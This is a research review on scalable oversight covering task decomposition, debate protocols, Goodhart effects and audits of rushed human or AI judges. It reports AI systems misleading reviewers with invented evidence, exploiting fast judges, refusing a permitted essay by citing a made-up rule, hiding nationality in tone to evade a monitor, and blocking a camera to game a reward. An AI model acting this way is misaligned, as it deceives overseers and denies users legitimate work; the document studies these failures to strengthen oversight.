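Ought prefers switching between workers, provided they can leave notes. But the "person" with 15 minutes is then several people, who may have different standards. Those differences matter little for arithmetic but a lot for judging the quality of a summary.

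Ought also limits the size of the tree by giving each question a budget of calls to workers. Suppose a question has a budget of 100 calls. The worker might allow up to 60 for checking a paper's code and up to 30 for checking its data. If checking the code takes only 20, the other 40 go back to the worker, who can use them for something else.

Ought calls the references in Christiano's guess about general relativity "pointers". They let workers handle material that is too long to read in the time they have. Nobody can read a book in 15 minutes, but a worker can pass someone else a pointer to chapter 7 and ask whether that chapter contradicts chapter 2. Without pointers, no worker could receive a list of a million items or arrange for others to sort it.

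One skeptic compares this way of working to presenting a report at a meeting and leaving before something comes up that you could have explained. Ought suggests keeping every question open after someone has answered it, so that later workers can improve the answer and mark anything that relied on the old one as out of date. The system then needs a good way to choose which open question someone should work on next.

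### Ought's experiments with people

Ought (2018) tried two versions. In the first, 7 to 10 people from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organizations met online for seven one-hour sessions. They mostly answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, and usually had 90 seconds for each contribution. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few.

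Splitting the work therefore took 6 to 24 times as long. At that rate, a team of short-lived workers would need 24 to 96 hours to replace one four-hour review. The overhead might be smaller with more practice or for questions too big for one person, but a developer should measure it before assuming that splitting the work adds little time.

The 90-second limit also made people frantic. Ought became more optimistic about limiting how much each worker can read and write, for example to 400 characters, than about limiting their time. This still forces people to split up the work, but lets each worker think about a small piece for as long as they need. The drawback is that it no longer controls how long the deliberation takes.

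In the second version, people worked one after another on mathematical programming puzzles, each spending ten minutes and leaving notes for the next person. They made 281 attempts at 40 problems and solved four. This result is better than it sounds, because the average problem got only about 70 minutes of work and some participants couldn't have solved the puzzles alone. Participants also sometimes introduced bugs that later ones had no reason to suspect. *Solving math problems by relay* concludes that the results are weak evidence on the larger question, because the choice of problems, the teams or the software could each explain the failures.

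Ought (2020) then tested whether people could judge an argument without any one judge seeing all of it. An expert read a film review and made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and supported those with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine the argument. Each judge saw one step and rated how likely it was to hold. If the judges' combined rating of any step was too low, the procedure rejected the claim.

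| What the judges saw | Accuracy on 49 claims, best settings |
|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 65% |
| The claim, smaller claims and quotations, in separate steps | 69% |

Ought chose the settings, such as how low a rating had to be to reject a claim, after seeing the results. Other reasonable settings reduced the 69% to 59% or 55%, and the data can't show whether the extra level helped. Judges rating the same step also disagreed widely.

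Rejecting a claim whenever judges reject one of its steps becomes more of a problem as the tree grows. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, they accept an argument with 4 sound steps 66% of the time and one with 40 sound steps only 1.5% of the time.

The false claims that got through are more worrying. Under one setting there were nine, and in eight of them judges overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. In another kind of mistake, the evidence was misleading. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations mentioned "rich kids" and "slumming brats". The whole review made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered over several passages and wouldn't fit in a short quotation. Someone who spent ten minutes reading the review would probably have got this right, but adding more judges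 with the same quotations probably wouldn't have helped.

### Splitting tasks among language models

Language models make much larger trees practical. In early experiments with GPT-3, EleutherAI found that splitting up arithmetic problems greatly improved the model's results. But GPT-3 was bad at arithmetic, and newer models can do much more in a single pass.

*Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compares the alternatives on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Answering immediately gave 33% accuracy. Reasoning step by step in a single response gave 93% and used about 400 tokens (pieces of text) per problem. Planning subtasks and carrying them out in separate calls gave 92% and used about 2,400 tokens, six times as many. Dividing the reasoning among several calls therefore did not improve accuracy. These problems are short enough to solve in a single response, so the result may not carry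 over to harder ones.

More steps can also reduce accuracy. Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, treat a task as a choice among many possible answers, which a model can split into a series of smaller choices. They find that the error rate grows as a power of the number of options. If each choice has too few options, splitting makes the result worse. Otherwise, there is a best number of steps.

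Suppose a model choosing among n options errs √n percent of the time, and one wrong choice ruins the answer.

| How the model picks one of 1,024 answers | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 1 choice among 1,024 | 32% |
| 2 choices among 32 | 11% |
| 5 choices among 4 | 10% |
| 10 choices among 2 | 13% |

Smaller choices are easier, but there are more of them to get wrong. Correcting errors at each step can keep those mistakes from reaching the final result. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used this approach on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, splitting it into the smallest possible steps and giving each step to a separate model call. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Without error correction, a model that got each move right 99.99% of the time would almost never finish without a mistake.

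Errors in small steps are easy to correct because several calls can attempt the same step and the system can compare their answers. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent. If nine calls vote on every move, the majority is wrong about once in 80 million moves, and the whole solution is correct about 99% of the time.

Voting doesn't help if the calls make the same mistake, so the method also discards outputs whose form suggests an error, especially one that other calls are likely to share. The puzzle is also unusually easy to divide, since each move depends only on the current position and a known rule. Ought's judges had no such rule, and a vote among them wouldn't have fixed the mistake about the high-school activists, because all the judges were missing the same parts of the review.

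## Debate: checking a long deliberation with a short judgment

Nobody could check all the work of an amplification tree with a billion workers by hand. In a debate, two AI systems dispute an answer and narrow their disagreement to a single step, which a judge with limited time then checks. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Researchers have since studied which long deliberations a short judgment can verify, and how well real judges perform.

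### Ten levels, one path

In the ten-level tree, each person has one day and can ask ten questions. One model, the proposer, states the final answer and the ten answers that led to it. The other model, the critic, picks one that it considers wrong. The proposer gives the ten answers behind that one, and the critic picks again. After nine picks, they reach a worker at the bottom of the tree. The judge spends a day on that worker's question and compares the result with the proposer's answer.

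The critic can also stop earlier by accepting all ten answers and objecting to the conclusion the worker above drew from them. The judge then spends a day doing that worker's job with the same ten answers.

This works because a wrong final answer must come from either a mistake by the top worker or an error in at least one of the ten answers, and a good critic can follow the error down to a step that the judge can check. If the final answer is right, an honest proposer can give right answers at every level, and the critic has no error to find. An answer counts as "right" here if it is what the tree would have returned, even if it is false.

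The judge needs about a day no matter how many levels the tree has, but the debaters may need much more time. To know which of the first ten answers is wrong, the critic has to know what groups of 111 million workers would have said, so it must either do their work or have a faster way to learn their answers.

### The 2023 theorem

The original theory assumed debaters with practically unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved a version for debaters with realistic limits. The paper represents human judgment as an oracle, H, a black box that takes a short yes-or-no question, such as whether a study has a clear flaw, and returns a person's answer in a single step. The long deliberation is a computation that follows written instructions and consults H along the way.

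The theorem covers polynomial-time computations, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A debate can verify the result of any such computation with a constant number of questions to H, however long the computation is.

Formally, suppose the computation takes T steps (here T counts steps, not hours of thought) and asks H questions of l bits. Writing O(f) for "at most a constant times f", there is a debate protocol in which:

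- the honest debater runs in time O(T log T);
- the verifier, a simple program that can consult H, runs in time O(l log T);
- the verifier asks H only O(1) questions;
- the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the protocol, the proposer writes out the whole computation, the critic names one step it says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. The verifier can also question separate copies of each debater that can't communicate, which makes it harder for a debater to lie consistently.

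People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem treats each answer from H as a random draw. Suppose a model reviews the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn and must leave out studies with clear flaws. The proposer gives a 75% chance that a person would call a particular study flawed. If the critic objects, human raters judge the study, and the proposer wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%.

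The number of questions the verifier must ask now depends on how sensitive the computation is to small changes in people's answers. If shifting H's probabilities by up to ε shifts the probability of the final result by at most Kε, the verifier needs O(K²) questions. This number doesn't grow with the length of the deliberation, but it can still be enormous. For K = 1, the constants in the paper require about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. If each answer took a day, as in the ten-level tree, the judges would do only 56 times less work than the whole tree would take. A more careful proof could probably reduce this a lot.

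### What the theorem assumes

The most important assumption is that the debaters can write out the long deliberation as steps that a person could check. Someone with enough patience could then check all of it without a debate, so the debate only saves time. A contract can meet this condition if the model justifies every clause. A doctor's hunch after 30 years of seeing patients probably can't, and neither can a model's correct prediction if the model can't turn its reasons into an argument. A further theorem covers models that devise their own plan instead of following instructions, but they still have to justify the plan step by step.

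The debaters also have to predict human answers very accurately. The proposer may need a million of these answers to complete the computation, and real people answer only the few questions that the verifier asks about. Needing so few real answers could make training on long deliberation affordable. Once the model is in use, no person answers any questions, and the developer trusts the model's output unless the critic objects.

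Finally, the theorems allow for noise in H, but they don't cover people who reliably get some questions wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that problem open. It matters because a dishonest debater could steer the dispute toward those questions.

### 43 bits for a trillion gates

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They start with a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. For example, a gate might output 1 only if both its inputs are 1.

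The proposer writes down the output of all s gates, and the critic names one that it says is wrong. The judge reads the gate's number, which takes log₂ s bits, then the gate's output and two inputs, which are three more bits. So the judge reads at most

log₂ s + 3 bits.

For a trillion gates, that is about 40 + 3 = 43 bits.

A more general theorem covers every problem that debate can efficiently decide. This class, PSPACE/poly, contains the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and some fixed extra information for each problem size, however long it takes. For a problem n bits long, the judge needs to read only O(log n) bits. The judge's own reasoning might be much longer than that, but the proposer can write it out too, and the critic can point to a mistake in it.

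The judge can't read much less. If the answer depends on every bit of an n-bit problem, the judge has to read at least log₂ n bits, or about 20 for a problem a million bits long. Choosing at random what to read saves at most about three bits.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power and don't include a human-judgment oracle. How consulting one would affect the judge's workload is an open question.

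### Why bits are not hours

A person can check one gate in a few seconds. Judging whether a study has a clear flaw also produces a one-bit answer, but it could take an afternoon, and the final check in the ten-level tree takes a day. Each of these counts as a single question in the theorems. A developer who wants to know how many hours the judging takes has to measure how long people need for the hardest step that a critic might choose.

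People also make mistakes while checking. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyzes a person who questions a single model and accepts its claim once it passes enough checks. In one example, an organizer checks a conference schedule for conflicts. If the schedule breaks 5% of its requirements, the organizer must check 59 requirements at random to have a 95% chance of finding a problem. But if each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, a perfect schedule has only a 55% chance of passing all 59.

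A critic who knows where the conflict is can reduce the 59 checks to one. Without such a critic, smaller checks help only if each is easy enough to offset their greater number. In Zhang and colleagues' model, whether they help depends on the person's effort, expertise and fatigue, and on the mental load of each check.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

The proposer would have to produce a billion days of work to write out every step of the ten-level tree, even though the judge looks at only one of those days. The debaters could instead produce only the steps on the path they follow, as in the opening example. But this gives a dishonest proposer a way to win, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

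Suppose x is the product of two prime numbers, each 300 digits long. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that x isn't prime, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest proposer claims that x is prime, divides the candidates for its smaller factor into ten ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. The critic knows that one of these ten claims is false, but not which, so it has to guess and will probably pick a true one. The same problem arose unplanned in earlier debate experiments.

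Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with this by changing the critic's job. In their protocol, which they first published in 2025, the critic estimates probabilities and doesn't have to locate the flaw:

1. The proposer divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The critic estimates how likely they are to be true.
3. The proposer picks one whose estimate it considers wrong, and they continue with that claim.
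4. At each level, the proposer says whether the critic's estimate for the current claim is too high or too low. It earns a reward if the critic's estimates for the next set of smaller claims bear this out.
5. At the last level, a human answer replaces the critic's estimates.

In the example, the critic can say that x is certainly not prime and that each range has a 10% chance of containing the smaller factor. The proposer doesn't know where the factor is either, so it can't tell which estimate to attack. Whichever range it picks, the estimate will probably be off by only ten percentage points, and by about one at the next level, so the proposer gains very little by lying.

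The critic needs somewhat more computing power than the proposer, but the proven bound on that power grows quickly with the number of smaller claims. For q claims, the bound includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, which is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten.

### Stable arguments

The new rule also makes some correct arguments lose. If a conclusion needs all of its smaller claims to be true, a dishonest critic can express a little doubt about each one, and the doubts add up. The guarantee for honest proposers therefore requires a stable argument. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim's answer has at most an ε chance of being wrong,

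P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρε,

however the errors are related to each other. The 2025 version of the paper had a mistake in this definition, which the July 2026 version corrects.

If a conclusion needs all ten of its smaller claims, ρ is 10, because a 1% chance of error in each can produce a 10% chance of error overall. If a conclusion instead needs the support of most studies, and two thirds of them support it, then errors have to affect a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, to overturn it. For the conclusion to be wrong every time, the supporting studies have to be wrong at least 25% of the time on average, so ρ is 4.

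An honest critic can still defeat a false argument that isn't stable, so a lack of stability doesn't help false arguments win. It does make debate less useful, because true arguments may lose. Mathematical proofs are an obvious example of unstable arguments, since a single wrong step can ruin them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having debaters prove mathematical claims in a form that a computer can check, and using debate only for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

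### A critic who picks at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The proposer divides its claim into smaller claims and says which are true. The critic calculates ρ for that step and wins immediately if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, the critic picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that claim.

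If the proposer's answer is wrong, each of the critic's picks has at least a 1/ρ chance of being another wrong answer. After d picks, the critic has caught the error with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, even without knowing which claim is false, so catching it takes at most ρᵈ debates on average.

In the ten-level tree, each debate involves nine picks and ends with a one-day judgment. Suppose every answer in the tree depends on its ten smaller answers in the same way:

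| What each answer depends on | ρ | Debates needed, on average, to catch an error |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must be yes | 10 | 1 billion |
| More than half must be yes, and 6 are | 6 | 10 million |
| More than half must be yes, and 7 are | 3.5 | 79,000 |
| More than half must be yes, and 8 are | 2.7 | 6,800 |
| More than half must be yes, and all 10 are | 2 | 512 |

With eight yeses out of ten, people would spend about 6,800 days judging, compared with a billion days of work in the tree. If every answer needs all ten, the debates save no time. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can use fewer than about ρᵈ human answers unless it writes out more of the tree or relies on some information about how people judge.

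## Detecting outputs that win approval only under the shorter budget

Suppose one research summary in 1,000 cites a study that doesn't exist. Reviewers need three hours to discover this, and until then they rate the summary above all the others. On randomly chosen summaries, one-hour and four-hour verdicts agree 99.9% of the time. But if a developer generates 1,000 summaries of each paper and keeps the one with the highest one-hour rating, about 63% of the summaries it keeps will cite an invented study, because the chance that a batch contains at least one such summary is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰.

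Training, like picking the best of many outputs, makes highly rated outputs more common, including those whose flaws take longer than the time budget T to notice. A budget that looks long enough for ordinary outputs can therefore be too short for a trained model's outputs.

### The best of 100 outputs

Let q be an output's quick score, s its slow score, and e the error in the quick score:

q = s + e.

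Suppose s and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Then q has variance 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest quick score among 100 outputs is on average about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5 units above the mean. Since s and e have equal variance, each accounts for half of that on average, and the slow score of that output is only about 1.8 units above the mean.

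Selection still helped, because a random output would have scored 0. But the quick score overstates the improvement by a factor of two, even though its errors average zero on random outputs.

### When a few errors are enormous

The outcome can be much worse if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution. The table gives the winner's average scores under normal errors and under errors from a heavy-tailed distribution (Student's t with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to variance 1).

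| Outputs compared | Quick score, normal errors | Slow score, normal errors | Quick score, heavy tails | Slow score, heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 17 | 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 81 | 0.1 |

If errors are normally distributed, comparing more outputs keeps improving the winner. If they are heavy-tailed, the winner among a million outputs is hardly better than a random output, and worse than the winner among 100. A slow score of 10 practically never occurs, but an error of 50 sometimes does, so the winner is usually the output with the largest error.

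*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves the general result. If the errors are independent of s and their tail is sufficiently heavier, then

E[s | q ≥ t] → E[s] as t → ∞.

Selecting for ever higher quick scores eventually gives no improvement. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the measure and the goal can even become negatively correlated, and further optimization then does harm.

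Whether errors depend on quality also matters. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that the two are independent and gives an example in which the highest-scoring outputs are the worst. This could happen with research summaries, because a dishonest summary can invent whatever results would impress a reviewer, while an honest one is limited to what the paper found.

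### Wen and colleagues' experiment and the attempt to repeat it

An influential 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues tested this on people, with time limits of 3 and 10 minutes. In all three set-ups, training increased the share of wrong outputs that people accepted.

| Task and training reward | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, scored by a model of people's ratings of arguments | 41% | 65% |
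| Answers, scored by a model of chatbot users' preferences | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, rewarded for passing the two easiest tests | 30% | 48% |

People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds on average compared with 540, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their mistakes. The wrong programs had become harder to read, so people relied more on tests they wrote themselves, and some wrong programs passed all of those tests. In the question-answering task, the trained model supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence.

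In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later described serious problems they had found in the code. The questions were about long stories, but the code cut the stories off so early that the model usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model didn't see the story at all. The code also cut short about 30% of the programming problems.

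The researchers repeated the set-up based on chatbot users' preferences, this time with full stories, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the other two set-ups or the tests on people.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate a person who has no time to check a long text. On that reading, the experiment shows what happens when a judge can check almost nothing, and the repeat shows how much better training can go when the judge has the material. Neither gives a good estimate of how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading answers.

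### Judges that agree on ordinary outputs

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the same problem with AI judges. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard and trained smaller models to imitate its scores. They then used these smaller judges to train other models and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

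Models trained on scores from a judge that scored immediately learned to exploit it, and the large judge's ratings of them eventually fell. When a smaller judge that reasoned first gave the scores, the large judge's ratings kept rising. On ordinary outputs, however, the immediate judge agreed with the large judge slightly more than the reasoning judge did, scoring 88 to its 86, where 100 is perfect agreement. A developer would probably choose the immediate judge based on these figures.

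More reasoning by the judge reduced exploitation. Liu and colleagues compared judges that reasoned for an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, and models exploited the 43-token judge most severely.

The large judge gave high ratings to bad outputs. For example, when asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, one trained model refused, cited an invented rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training, preferred the model's creative writing to a baseline about 90% of the time.

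A person who asked for an essay would notice in seconds if the model refused to write it, but a fast AI judge and a slower one can both miss the refusal. Comparing the two judges would not reveal such a flaw, so an audit of AI judges also needs some human ratings.

### MONA: approving each step in advance

An agent can also spread a trick over several steps, each of which looks acceptable within T. MONA removes the incentive to do this by relying on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on three tasks.

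In the programming task, the agent wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, then programs that passed those tests but failed better ones. The agent trained with MONA earned less reward during training, but its programs did better on the held-out tests.

In the lending task, the agent had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the rewritten version. Nationality perfectly predicted the right decision in the data. Under ordinary training, the agent learned to signal nationality through tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and raised doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. The MONA agent didn't do this, and it scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

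The third task was a grid game in which the agent was supposed to push one block into a hole. With ordinary training, it blocked a camera so that it could score by pushing in two. MONA prevented this too, but when the overseer's estimates were too noisy, the agent failed to do the task.

MONA's lower score in the lending task is a drawback only if one wants the agent to use nationality. Basing approval on results would let the agent learn good strategies that the overseer can't foresee, but it can also lead the agent to cheat again. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the lending task on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its tone.

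Single outputs with hidden flaws remain a problem under MONA. Letting the agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make the problem worse, because it gives the agent another chance to persuade the overseer. In *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Daniel Filan also raises Richard Ngo's objection that an overseer who imagines where a step will lead can imagine it wrongly, and so approve the start of a bad plan. Lindner, who helped develop MONA, expects that steps that prepare a later trick will look odd for the task, and that overseers will therefore tend to rate them lower even if they don't recognize the trick.

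Developers can make the overseer's job easier by choosing steps small enough to judge accurately within the deliberation budget T. They still have to test whether the overseer would reach the same judgments with a longer budget.

### An audit with 400 outputs

To find out whether training has exploited a budget of T = 10 minutes, a developer can compare it with four hours:

1. Generate summaries of the same papers with the model before and after training on the ten-minute target.
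2. Mix them together, so that reviewers don't know which model wrote which.
3. Have reviewers rate summaries for ten minutes each, until they have approved 200 from each model.
4. Have them continue to four hours on all 400.
5. For each model, count the reversals, meaning summaries that reviewers approved at ten minutes and rejected at four hours.

Instead of a trained model's outputs, the developer can use the best of 100 by quick score.

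Suppose reviewers reverse 10 of the 200 ordinary summaries (5%) and 40 of the 200 optimized ones (20%). The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95/200 + 0.20 × 0.80/200) ≈ 0.063.

The interval therefore runs from about 9 to 21 points, so chance is a poor explanation.

Harmless noise is a poor explanation for a higher reversal rate among optimized outputs too, because it would make their rate lower. In the example with normal errors, if reviewers approve anything with an above-average score, they would reverse 25% of the random outputs they had approved but only about 1% of the best-of-100 winners, which scored well above the threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, they would reverse nearly half of the best-of-a-million winners. A higher reversal rate among optimized outputs is therefore a warning sign. A larger average drop in rating is weaker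 evidence, since selection produces one even with normal errors.

The human study in *RLHS* resembles an audit. In it, 200 people shopped with the help of a chatbot and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5, first immediately and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirements.

| Chatbot's training | Immediate rating | Later rating | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
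| Feedback after simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The two chatbots received nearly the same immediate ratings but clearly different later ones. The change came from new information rather than further thought, so it doesn't show that four hours of deliberation would have had the same effect.

### What to do with the result

If the optimized summaries have a clearly higher reversal rate, the developer should stop treating ten-minute approval as evidence that training is working. It should then read the reviewers' notes on the 40 reversed summaries. If reviewers found most of the flaws within an hour, a one-hour budget may be enough. If they found most of them by running the code, a quick way to run it may help more than extra time.

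The developer should also collect new four-hour ratings of optimized summaries and add them to the predictor's training data, which otherwise contains few examples of such flaws. Until the predictor improves, training for fewer steps or choosing the best of 10 summaries instead of 100 is safer. After retraining, the developer needs a new audit, because the model's summaries may now have flaws that take longer than the new budget to notice. The developer should keep the audit's ratings out of training, or the model will learn to pass the audit.

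A small difference is less informative. If the rates were 5% and 6%, the interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 5 points, so training could still have doubled the rate of reversals.

The four-hour part of the audit takes 1,600 hours, most of a year's work for one person. Auditing a four-hour budget at 40 hours per summary would take one person eight years. With only 50 summaries from each model, that audit would take two years, but the same 15-point difference would have an interval of about 2 to 28 points.

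### Failures too rare to appear in the sample

If a model makes a disastrous recommendation once in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 200 has a 2% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require a sample of about 30,000, which would take one full-time reviewer 60 years at four hours per output.

*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) proves a more general limit for people and AI systems that learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. In some cases, two parties whose beliefs differ by an amount ν need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they can start to resolve the difference. With D possible situations, ν can be as small as about e⁻ᴰ, so the number of samples needed can grow exponentially with D. Nayebi concludes that in large task spaces, finite sampling will always leave some room for reward hacking.

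The proof relies on specially constructed cases, so it doesn't predict how often a real model will fail. But it supports Nayebi's advice to concentrate on situations where mistakes would do the most harm, and to search for failures deliberately. For example, the developer could add 200 summaries of drug-safety papers to the audit, and pay people to find papers that the model summarizes badly. The developer would need to report the reversal rates from these extra summaries separately, since the summaries don't represent ordinary use.

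### When more time makes the judge easier to persuade

The audit relies on reviewers being harder to fool after four hours than after ten minutes. This can fail if a misleading output becomes more convincing the longer they study it. Suppose a research proposal comes with a long, misleading appendix. Reviewers rate the proposal 60 out of 100 after skimming the appendix for ten minutes, and 85 after studying it for four hours. The longer review doesn't reverse their approval, so the audit detects no problem, and a 40-hour audit might make the proposal look even better.

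One way to detect such outputs is to give some reviewers a proposal's factual claims without its arguments and have them check each claim against independent sources. If 90% of proposals win approval from people who read them in full, but only 60% pass when others check the claims separately, the text is probably persuading readers of more than the evidence supports. This method works less well for questions about what someone should value, because there may be few factual claims to check.

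The developer can also plant errors in some proposals and see whether reviewers catch more of them with more time. If they catch fewer, the longer budget is making review worse. Catching more would be encouraging, but planted errors may differ from the ones that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but did little better than chance on programs that RLHF had made misleading.
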